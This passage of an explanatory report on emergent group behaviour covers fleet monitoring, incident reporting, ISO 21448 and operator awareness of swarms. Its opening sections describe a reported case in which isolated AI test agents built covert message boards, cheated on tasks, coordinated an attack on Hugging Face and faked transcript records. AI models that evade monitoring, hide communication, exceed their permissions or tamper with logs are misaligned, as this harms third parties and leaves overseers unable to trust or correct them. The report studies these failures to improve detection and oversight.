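The alerts of June and July came from scanning, a crash and account activity, which are signs of an ordinary intrusion or fault and don't measure whether agents are acting as a group. People found the message board only by investigating. They found it on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, so the failure at that point was one of judgement. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know what the board was or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

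A simple limit on messages would have helped. These agents were supposed to be isolated, so the limit would have been zero, but from 8 to 13 July they sent each other more than 500 messages an hour on average. Any change-point detector would have flagged this almost at once if someone had thought to count entries in the package store. However, nobody had designed the store as a communication channel, and a monitor on the official channels would have detected no messages.

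The repairs in early July also fixed only part of the cause. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and withdrew a shared password, but the tests still contained impossible tasks and the agents still tended to look for help from others. The agents set up a new board by another method the day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI's products use an automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, but the company had not used it in these tests. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on some of the recorded runs, in preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This suggests that software watching one agent at a time could have interrupted the attack, because many of the individual actions were clearly not allowed, whereas each robot at the doorway kept to its own limits. But because these runs were already known to be bad, the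 experiments don't measure how often the reviewer would stop harmless work.

### Was the attack emergent?

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, so part of what happened seems to reflect a weakness the agents shared. OpenAI found that agents had also learned during training to cheat and to probe their surroundings. A single agent with an impossible task might well have tried to break out.

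The timing is the best evidence of influence between agents. Hundreds dropped other projects and turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, after one agent posted a method that another had confirmed. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI had started the agents in several batches between 8 and 11 July, so if each had followed the same inclination separately, they would probably have turned to Hugging Face at different times, depending on when they started and how their work was going.

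METR also thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some experiments needed one agent to sacrifice its task while others observed the result. METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring during the period METR studied.

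The cheating was thus probably a property of the model, while the division of labour and the sudden common target were emergent. Rerunning the same tasks without the shared store could test this. But METR had no access to the main model, and OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

### Reading the traces

An interaction trace is a record of which agent sent what to whom, and what each did next. METR built one from 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

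Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), so people could not read them all. The investigators had other agents do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days. Those agents made mistakes, one of which was to overlook a large amount of data. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that the reading agents had been deliberately misleading.

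The agents under investigation had also altered some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of a command or its result. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. More skilful tampering would be harder to find, so a log is only reliable evidence if the agents it describes can't write to it.

### Comparing agents with one another and with their past

Anomaly detection across agents looks for agents that behave differently from the rest, which suits cases where a single agent is hijacked or confused. It would have failed on the message board on 11 July, because nearly every agent there had joined the attack and the unusual ones were those that had not. The 1,200 agents on the board would still have stood out if compared with the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started on the test. Whether the monitor finds anything can therefore depend on the comparison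 group.

Unexpected similarities between agents that should be isolated are as informative as differences. Copies of one model will often come up with the same plan, so similar plans are weak evidence of communication. But if one agent invents an arbitrary name containing a long number and the same name appears in fifty other transcripts, the agents almost certainly have a communication channel.

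Detecting slow change requires comparing an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures in four categories into a single score. The response consistency category, weighted at 0.30, covers whether an agent's answers to equivalent questions keep the same meaning, whether its reasoning follows similar steps, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The tool use category, weighted at 0.25, covers which tools an agent chooses, in what order, and with what settings. The index uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its measure for the settings.

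A single score is convenient but can hide a serious change. If the three measures of tool use count equally, the complete collapse of one lowers the index by only about 0.08. An operator would do better to also set a separate alarm for each measure. The measure of meaning also requires equivalent questions to recur, as they do at a help desk. An agent that spends four days on one impossible task provides few such questions to compare.

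An agent may also drift without interacting with others, because its record of past work has grown long or because its developer has updated the model. Running the agent alone with the same inputs can separate these causes from an effect of the group.

### Finding the agent and the step to blame

When a group of agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent caused the failure, and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They then tested three ways of using a language model to identify the agent and the step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and stronger reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were still not accurate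 enough for practical use.

Models have improved much since then, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. METR's trouble with its analysis agents in 2026 suggests that long logs are still hard to analyse, although summarising an attack is a different task from labelling a failed one.

Even with better models, the question would still be limited by its labels, which assume that a failure has one responsible agent and one decisive step. That assumption fits an agent that misreads a file, but not a deadlock, where every participant is necessary to the failure and none has made a mistake of its own.

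The Hugging Face attack also fits it badly. Removing the agent that started the main message board, which might seem the natural one to blame, would probably have changed little besides the board's name. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, and agents had been improvising boards since May. Removing the impossible tasks or the shared package store would have been much more likely to prevent the attack, but neither appears in a list of agents and steps.

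## How do developers and regulators learn of new hazards?

OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they did not know why it mattered, and the tests continued. The people who design, test and regulate a system can learn from a newly found behaviour only if they hear about it in a form they can use.

### From one surprise to shared knowledge

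Suppose many venues use the cloakroom robots described earlier, and three robots at one venue get stuck at a doorway, each giving way to another. The news has to pass through six steps before the other venues can benefit from it.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The robots save what they sensed, sent and decided before and during the jam | The jam clears before it breaks a limit, so nothing triggers a recording |
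| Triage | An engineer works out whether the alarm came from a real hazard, a badly written limit or missing data | Staff close the case because nobody was hurt |
| Hazard record | The manufacturer notes the conditions, the cause, the possible harm and who has to act | The record names one robot and omits the other two |
| New test scenario | Engineers recreate the doorway and vary the number of robots | The test has one real controller and scripted neighbours |
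| Changed limit | Only one robot at a time may approach a doorway | Some venues never install the update |
| Report to others | Other venues, manufacturers and the regulator learn of the hazard | Nobody has a duty to tell them |

Near misses tend to drop out at the first two steps. A jam that clears after 12 seconds delays no coats and draws no complaints, but it has the same cause as one that blocks an exit. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety issue even when it causes no harm, because "getting lucky doesn't scale".

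Interaction data are often missing even when a recording exists. If drones from two councils swerve towards each other over a bridge, each council's log contains its own drone's decision but only the movements of the other drone. An investigator needs both logs, recorded with synchronised clocks, to establish that each drone was reacting to the other.

Companies also have reasons to keep such logs private, because the logs expose weaknesses to competitors and reveal customers' movements. For example, other companies cannot build a test from Waymo's confidential records of the San Francisco stops.

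When several organisations operate a system, it may be unclear who should keep the hazard record. One council's update can also make another council's record wrong without anyone there knowing.

### From road recordings back to simulation

In *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles through Seamless Integration*, Mauritz (2019) followed most of this process for software that changes lanes on motorways. At every step, his runtime monitor compared the software's action with its written requirements and looked up the traffic situation in a list of situations that the software had already handled correctly in simulation. To make the lookup possible, the monitor reduced each situation to the features mentioned in the requirements, such as the lanes and the relative positions of nearby vehicles.

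If either check failed, the monitor recorded the situation and the ones that had led up to it. Engineers need this history because a single moment rarely explains a fault. They can usually read the logs of a test drive within days, but Mauritz noted that unless a customer's car had a wireless connection, they might not get its logs until the next workshop visit, months or years later.

His results show how much work triage can involve. The monitor flagged eight of 24 simulated tests that engineers had written by hand. Three involved real errors during a lane change. In three others the monitor lacked data about slip roads, and in the last two it and the lane-change software interpreted unknown lane markings differently. At first the monitor had flagged every lane change, and a requirement had to be rewritten because it forbade changing lanes when the car was more than 0.4 metres from the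 centre of its lane, which no car can avoid when changing lanes.

The monitor also missed a failure. In one test, the car could not reach its exit because a line of closely spaced vehicles filled the lane it had to cross. The monitor passed the test because the software broke no requirement, but a person marked it as failed, and the developers later fixed the fault. A monitor can easily miss group behaviour in the same way.

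Mauritz then replayed recordings from two German motorways. The list of tested situations at that point held 77 distinct entries.

| Traffic | Length | Share of situations already tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulated traffic (four runs) | About 10½ minutes each | 12% to 17% |
| A39 motorway | 6 min 34 s | 1.57% |
| A2 motorway | 5 min 53 s | 0.68% |
| A2 again, after seven new tests based on its log | 5 min 53 s | 10.37% |

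Engineers tend to write the simplest scene that triggers the behaviour they want to test, such as a single slow car ahead. All the handwritten tests also had two lanes in each direction, while the A2 has three. The seven new tests had about ten other vehicles each and brought the list to 369 situations.

The improvement is real but less impressive than it looks, because Mauritz measured it on the same recording that supplied the new tests. The A39 recording would have been a fairer check. The software also failed three of the seven tests, but Mauritz counted the situations they covered as tested anyway, because he couldn't fix the software without its source code.

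Every log came from one car, which is a larger limitation for studying group behaviour. Its neighbours appear in the log as moving objects, and in the new tests they follow a script. Engineers can use these tests to find out how one car copes with dense traffic. To reproduce the jam at the doorway, engineers would have to run the real software of all three robots, so that each could react to the others.

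### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that road vehicles cause when nothing in them is broken. ISO (2022) calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards the "safety of the intended functionality". These hazards may come from an incomplete specification or from the limits of a sensor or an algorithm, while broken parts fall under ISO 26262. Emergent behaviour therefore fits naturally within ISO 21448. The standard's scope includes remote assistance and communication with a back office, so it could cover a backlog of requests to remote staff. It excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO lists it as due for revision.

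The standard sorts scenarios into four areas. The examples here are from driverless taxis:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: one car crosses a junction with a dark traffic light | Area 4: a harmless mix of traffic that nobody has tested |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a car approaches standing water | Area 3: before anyone had seen it, hundreds of cars asking for help at once |

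Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas in different ways. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They warn that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk, so one scenario in area 3 could be more dangerous than all those in area 2.

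Some of area 3 will always remain at release, so the standard requires manufacturers to define a field monitoring process before release and carry it out during operation. They may have to reopen the risk evaluation if a new hazard appears or something they assumed, such as a traffic rule, changes. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the monitoring includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate.

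*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a BMW team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the Personal Pilot L3 fleet. A car makes this manoeuvre to bring itself to a safe state when it cannot continue normally. A team that sees the whole fleet could notice that ten manoeuvres happened on one street within a minute, if it compares times and places instead of reviewing each one separately.

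The standard does not guarantee that anyone will make this comparison. Reichenbächer and colleagues list three kinds of event that an onboard recorder can capture: an emergency reaction by the system, an unexpected takeover by the driver, and a transition to a minimal-risk condition. A taxi that stops and waits for an answer from remote staff may trigger none of them. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that the binding part of ISO 21448 contains few firm requirements compared with ISO 26262 or aerospace standards, so a manufacturer has a lot of freedom to decide what to record.

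### How likely is the next event to be new?

Nobody can list the scenarios in area 3, but the log of a running fleet gives a hint of how many are left. Suppose that a fleet has recorded 400 safety-relevant events, that its engineers have sorted them into types, and that 12 types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once / all events = 12 / 400 = 3%.

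The reasoning is to treat each event in the log as if it were the next to happen. That event would be new only if the log contained no other event of its type, which is true of 12 of the 400.

If the fleet has one event per 10,000 km, it has driven 4 million km so far. About one event in 33 should be of a new type, so the fleet should encounter a new type about every 330,000 km.

The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of events. For 400 events, that is an error of about four percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. The error for a log like this one is probably only one or two points, but even that matters, because a new type would appear every 670,000 km if the true chance were 1.5% and every 200,000 km if it were 5%. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing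 Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate this chance to within a fixed percentage of its true value for every possible distribution of types.

The method also assumes that events are independent, which is far from true in fleets. If a power cut added 1,593 stops of a single type to the log, the estimate would fall from 3% to 0.6%, although nobody would have learned anything about other hazards. The figure in kilometres would hardly change, because it depends only on the distance driven and the 12 types seen once. That figure is therefore safer to quote, and it makes sense to count a mass stop as one event.

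The share of data that falls into types with few examples depends on how finely engineers divide events. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorted by activity alone, the recordings fall into 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gives 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78. The share of the data in types with few examples rises each time, and with a still finer division about 95% falls into types with fewer than five examples. Similarly, engineers monitoring a fleet of driverless cars could classify a line of cars stuck behind one another as a "traffic jam", which they have seen hundreds of times, or as a separate type. They should fix the categories before counting, because otherwise they could choose categories that give almost any result they want.

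A software update invalidates the estimate because the 400 events came from the previous version. The new version may react differently to its neighbours, and types of event that used to be impossible may become common. A new city also invalidates the estimate because its streets, weather and habits are different. Growth can do the same, as with the invented taxi company discussed earlier, which had no backlog in a blackout until about 60 of its cars were affected.

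In each case the old log is still useful for tests, but the count has to start again. After the first new event the formula gives 1/1, or 100%, which is uninformative. A fleet of Waymo's size would drive another 4 million km in about four days, while 30 cars covering 200 km a day each would need almost two years. Even with the large fleet, developers would learn little about how the cars handle July fireworks from four days of driving in October.

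### Many surprises, each of them rare

Engineers often hope to make a system safe by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving on. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls this "drive/fail/fix" and warns that it may not be enough. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and the developers test for a billion miles. The last row of the table adds the Good–Turing estimate for each world.

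| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| After fixing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |
| Chance that the next surprise is new, before any fixes | Close to 0% | About 99% |

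The cars perform equally well during the test in both worlds, and the developers do the same amount of repair work afterwards, but in the second world the repairs achieve almost nothing. The developers could not tell from the crash rate alone which world they are in. They could tell by counting the fault types seen only once, as long as they count before making repairs. If they fix each fault the first time it appears, it won't come back, and every type will look like a one-off.

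It is not yet known whether real roads have very many rare kinds of hazard. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the statistical term for this pattern, on a 2018 slide. Mauritz found that new situations appeared more slowly as his recordings went on, and he took this as a sign that testing could cover a large share of motorway traffic, though perhaps not city streets. His evidence is weak, because new types become scarcer over time in almost any log and his recordings lasted only about six minutes. He also counted traffic situations, most of which are harmless, rather than hazards.

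In a more recent essay, Koopman gives a better reason to expect the second world. A surprise can be a new combination of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign looks much like a road worker holding up a portable one, but a driver should behave differently towards each. Emergent behaviour also consists of combinations, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of machines.

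If he is right, field monitoring can't find every unknown hazardous scenario (area 3 in ISO 21448). *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly says that, under the standard's approach, finding enough of these scenarios may cost more than anyone can afford, even when all the evidence about known ones looks good. Attempts to fix a known hazard may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

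Shared software adds a further difficulty. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a company whose cars handle dark traffic lights correctly 98% of the time. With 1,000 cars in the same blackout, about 20 would have trouble at the same time. He wants companies to plan for power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes before experiencing one. This also makes sense for emergent behaviour, because a company can prepare a way to move fifty stopped cars without knowing why they stopped.

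### What companies have to report

Companies share most of what they learn only when the law requires it. The main rules differ in what triggers a report, and this largely determines whether a regulator would hear of an incident in which many cars stopped at once but none was faulty and nothing collided.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Would such a mass stop qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | Critical incidents, such as collisions, and safety gaps that appear in use | Only if the manufacturer considers it a safety gap |
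| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | Crashes, and lesser occurrences that may affect safety | Probably, but each manufacturer reports on its own vehicles |
| The US crash-reporting order | Crashes | No, unless the stop contributes to a crash |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property | Only if it leads to harm of that kind, and road vehicles are largely exempt |
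| Voluntary incident databases | A submission or a news report | Yes, if somebody notices it |

The UN and EU vehicle rules come closest to the field monitoring in ISO 21448. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that the UN rule on lane keeping makes proactive monitoring a legal requirement. But these rules are based on vehicle approval, in which one manufacturer is responsible for one type of vehicle. If cars from three manufacturers blocked one another, the authorities might receive three reports, each about a car that had behaved correctly, and someone would have to notice that all three reports were about the same event.

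The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, issued its order in 2021 and loosened it in June 2025. The order requires companies to report crashes in which automated driving was in use, including some in which the automated car contributed to a collision between others without touching anything itself. The reports give researchers outside the companies a valuable record of crashes. However, companies would not have had to report the cars that honked all night or most of the long stops during the San Francisco power cut.

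On paper, the EU AI Act comes closest to covering emergent hazards. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to the harm directly or indirectly, so an incident can be reportable even if no broken component is found. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them in use and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. None of the other rules in the table mentions interaction as explicitly.

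These duties have little practical effect so far. In July 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The requirements will largely not apply to road vehicles and many drones, which come under separate EU product laws. Even where the duty to analyse interactions applies, it does not give a provider access to another company's logs.

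Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty could apply if a group of agents caused serious enough harm, even if each agent did roughly what it had been trained to do. It would not have covered the message board in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when a report would have been most useful, because no serious harm had yet occurred.

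Voluntary databases have no such threshold. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor gathers incidents from the news. Both can record a behaviour without anyone deciding which component was at fault. But because they depend on public accounts, they are more likely to include behaviour that people can see or hear, such as cars honking outside a bedroom window. News stories also rarely include the software versions, positions and messages that another developer would need to build a test.

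A reporting rule triggered by the number of machines involved would suit group behaviour better than one triggered by damage. A regulator could require a report whenever, say, ten or more machines stop within 500 metres of one another for over five minutes, whatever the cause and whoever owns them. A city could check compliance with its own cameras. For software agents, the equivalent trigger would be any message between agents that are supposed to work alone. Regulators would need some experience to find the right thresholds, and if they set one too low, they would receive too many reports of ordinary traffic jams.

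## How do operators notice and understand what a group of machines is doing?

An operator, the person who supervises, directs or assists a system while it works, has to notice a mass stop as it happens, whereas a regulator may hear of it days later. Human-factors researchers call the knowledge an operator needs situation awareness, and they usually follow Mica Endsley in dividing it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. At the cloakroom doorway, an operator would perceive that five robots are standing still, understand that three of them are giving way to one another, and project whether the jam will clear before more robots join it.

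An operator can reach the first level without the second, as OpenAI's responders did with the agents' message board.

An operator can often see what is wrong with a single robot by looking at it, but understanding a group requires seeing how its members move relative to one another over time. A photograph of six drones evenly spaced on a circle doesn't show whether they are circling or hovering, and an operator who follows one drone to find out will lose track of the other five. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, also points out that radio links often can't keep every robot's position up to date, and that a complete picture might overwhelm the operator anyway.

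Sharing the work between several people is also difficult because they can interpret the same information in contradictory ways, as Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) warn in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*. For example, one council may see good coverage of a flooded bridge while another sees drones about to collide.

### Recognising behaviour from motion

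Walker tested how well people recognise swarm behaviour when many of the robots don't take part in it. He recruited 72 people online to watch 24 videos of 2,048 simulated robots. In 18 of the videos, some robots gathered at a point, flocked or spread out, while the rest moved at random. In the other six, all the robots moved at random. In the first video of each behaviour, 50% of the robots moved at random. After a correct answer, that share rose halfway to 100% in the next video of the same behaviour, and after a wrong answer it fell halfway back to 50%.

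On average, people could still name the behaviour when 85% of the robots were moving at random, so only about 300 robots were producing the pattern. Someone who recognised the first video and then guessed among the four possible answers would average about 64%. Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise. People who watched longer could recognise flocking through more noise, probably because a flock needs time to settle on a direction. Viewing time made no clear difference for the other two behaviours. Several participants said they deliberately unfocused their eyes to take in the whole swarm.

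They were worst at recognising that there was no behaviour at all. Similarly, in the 2020 study *Evaluating the Potential of Drone Swarms in Nonverbal HRI Communication*, most participants saw some intelligence behind a drone swarm's random movements, and nearly all felt that the drones were following them in some way. An operator who looks at the screen to check a false alarm may therefore see a pattern that seems to confirm it.

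Walker's participants also chose from a short list of behaviours they knew about, but an operator may face one that nobody has named. Even a familiar behaviour can look different on another machine. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) reports that the same collective motions differed in scale, shape and timing across three robot platforms. Someone who learned to recognise flocking on one platform may need practice on another.

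### Every robot, a summary or a forecast

In a second experiment, Walker showed 26 people a swarm of 256 simulated robots and asked them to draw where it would be at the end of a 30-second trial. He scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the swarm's final outline by the total area that the two covered. In a third experiment, 21 people steered a flock around obstacles to a goal. Both experiments compared four displays:

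| Display | Numbers needed per update | Average prediction score | Time to steer to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot | 768 | 50.5% | No significant difference from the next display |
| The swarm's centre, an outline around it and another around its middle half | 34 | 51.2% | No significant difference from the first display |
| Up to eight robots on the edge | Up to 16 | 45.5% | Significantly longer than with any other display |
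| A sample of robots spread through the swarm | Varies | 46.9% | No significant difference from the first two |

The summary worked as well as the full display while using less than 5% of the data. But when Walker counted only predictions from the first half of each trial, when a warning would be most useful, the four displays no longer differed significantly overall. In the steering task, however, people judged the flock's direction best when they could see every robot.

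Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise, but people drew the swarm's predicted final outline most accurately when it was spreading out. Walker acknowledges that this is partly due to the scoring, because a small drawing error lowers the score more for a compact swarm. If the swarm fills a circle with a radius of 20 metres and someone draws one of 21 metres, the score is 91%. If the radius is 3 metres and someone draws 4 metres, the score is 56%.

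Better awareness was also only weakly related to control. The accuracy of people's estimates of the flock's position and direction accounted for about 5% of the variation in how quickly they reached the goal. People tended to prefer seeing the robots on the edge to seeing a sample spread through the swarm, although they steered more slowly with the edge display. Trust can also mislead. Walker cites earlier research in which more information about an automated system increased people's trust in it, and other work in which more information made people rely on the system less.

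A display can also show markers as gauges. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* uses two that suit moving groups. Polarisation is the length of the average of the robots' headings, with each heading treated as an arrow of length 1. It is 1 if all the robots move in the same direction and 0 if their headings cancel out. Milling order measures how consistently the robots move around their common centre. Six drones circling a point have a polarisation of 0 and a milling order of 1. If all six turn north, polarisation becomes 1 and milling order becomes 0. Gauges can also show swarm dynamics that people cannot detect visually, as information measures did in research cited by *Swarm Analytics* (2022).

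Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that summary displays such as heat maps can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults. A neat outline of the group can also hide that a dozen robots have lost contact. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on people working with swarms in emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends not only on having a person in charge but also on what that person can see, how the display presents uncertainty, and whether the person can override the system. A display could at least show how many robots have reported in the last few seconds.

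A display can also show operators a forecast of the group's movement. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had people guide a swarm to find targets over a delayed connection. The delay made the swarm harder to control, and a predictive display helped remove this effect. But a forecast relies on a model of the swarm, so it is likely to be wrong when the swarm does something the model doesn't include. If the display shows the forecast alongside the actual movement, the operator can use a mismatch between them as a warning.

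These displays show what a group is doing but not why. Explanations from individual robots may not help much. Each of the five robots at the doorway could correctly report that it was waiting for another robot to move, and the operator might still miss that the waiting was circular. A diagram with an arrow from each robot to the one it was waiting for would show this immediately. People who supervise software agents need this kind of diagram even more, because they have no movement to watch.

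An explanation can be wrong, and if it is convincing, the operator might stop looking further. A fair test would therefore include some false explanations to see whether people notice them, and measure how quickly people find the cause of a jam with and without explanations.

### When the group changes size

Robots join and leave a swarm as batteries run down or tasks change. Hunt and colleagues studied how these changes in swarm size affect operators, using seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, with the size changing by at most two drones from one clip to the next. Another 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24, with larger changes.

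Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy. Compared with clips where the size had not changed, workload tended to be the same or lower if the swarm had just grown, and the same or higher if it had just shrunk. Hunt and colleagues think that people ease into a slightly larger swarm, while the effort of watching a larger one lingers after it shrinks. When the size changed by eight or more drones at once, accuracy fell if the swarm grew and improved if it shrank, and the differences in workload faded.

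Hunt and colleagues interpret this fading as a "reset" caused by the shock of a large change, and suggest that designers could use large changes deliberately. The evidence for a reset is weak. They predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, but the results showed the opposite. With so few participants, the differences may also have been too small to detect. Suddenly increasing the number of machines to shock operators would be a poor idea anyway, because accuracy fell.

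When a task requires people to keep track of individual drones, it becomes harder as the number of drones grows. The number matters less when people can treat the swarm as a single mass. In *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017), online volunteers used simulated particles to push an object through a maze. The total force stayed the same however many particles there were. People were fastest with about 130 particles, and their times rose only gradually as the number approached 500.

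### One commander and about a hundred robots

OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested swarms in mock towns at army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's final exercise, in November 2021. A commander in a virtual-reality headset sent drones and ground robots to search buildings and find targets. On the main test days the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones. The commander could order a survey of a building and let the software choose the vehicles. Vehicles on the same task had the same colour on the display, and pointing at a vehicle showed its battery level and connection.

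Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Software used these data to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that level. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their paper's title.

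Overload was concentrated in certain periods. On 16 November the team launched as many vehicles as possible for visiting officials, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload, compared with about 5% during the rest of the shift. The highest estimate came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were blocked, and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been disabled by the exercise's mock enemies. The longest overload came during an attempt to find out how many vehicles were still active. Both came from trying to understand the state of the swarm, which suggests that a better summary of it could have helped.

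The 3.1% figure is uncertain. The researchers couldn't fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. One commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Stress also affects heart rate and breathing, so some of the estimated physical workload was probably stress. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and worked on the project since 2017, so a newly trained operator might well find the job harder.

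An operator with a low workload may still have poor awareness of what the machines are doing. For example, a commander may feel relaxed while failing to notice that two groups of drones are about to block each other. Adams and colleagues show that a skilled person can direct a large swarm through a mission, but they did not test whether that person notices unexpected group behaviour.

During the exercise, other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders, although IEEE Spectrum reported that people can manage such a swarm "single-handedly". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the human work into five roles, including a "swarm health engineer" who monitored the communications network and the condition of each machine. That role would have covered much of what overloaded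 the commander on 16 November.

### When it pays to wait

Vehicles that take off together often block one another. The commander in Adams and colleagues' study usually gave them time to resolve this themselves but stepped in sooner when visitors were watching, which added to the workload.

Some swarms also perform worse when an operator steps in too early, which researchers call neglect benevolence. Sycara (2016) contrasts this with the older idea of neglect tolerance, which is how well a robot performs when its operator leaves it alone. That idea assumes that performance declines with neglect. A swarm's performance may instead improve, because the robots need time to settle after one order before they can carry out the next one well.

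Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. They proved that it exists for a class of linear systems, whose rates of change are proportional to their current state, and found a way to calculate the best time to give an order.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A group of drones is spread over 80 metres, 160 metres from a bridge. The operator wants them within 10 metres of the bridge and spread over no more than 10 metres. While they are gathering, their spread halves every 10 seconds and their distance from the bridge stays the same. Once the operator orders them to the bridge, their distance halves every 10 seconds but their spread halves only every 60 seconds. The distance has to halve four times, which takes 40 seconds, and the spread has to halve three times.

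| Seconds of gathering before the order | Seconds needed after the order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 120 | 130 |
| 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 23⅓ | 40 | 63⅓ |
| 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 |

An operator who sends the order at once takes almost three times as long as one who waits about 23 seconds. In this example, each second too early adds five seconds and each second too late adds one, so an unsure operator should wait a little longer.

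Nagavalli and colleagues wrote in 2014 that operators have limited ability to judge the best moment to give input and could use automated help. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) then found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people could learn to come close to the best timing, and that displays could improve performance by showing the robots' progress towards agreement. In the 2012 experiment with the delayed connection, operators used neglect benevolence in two different ways with equal success, so there may be no single correct routine to teach.

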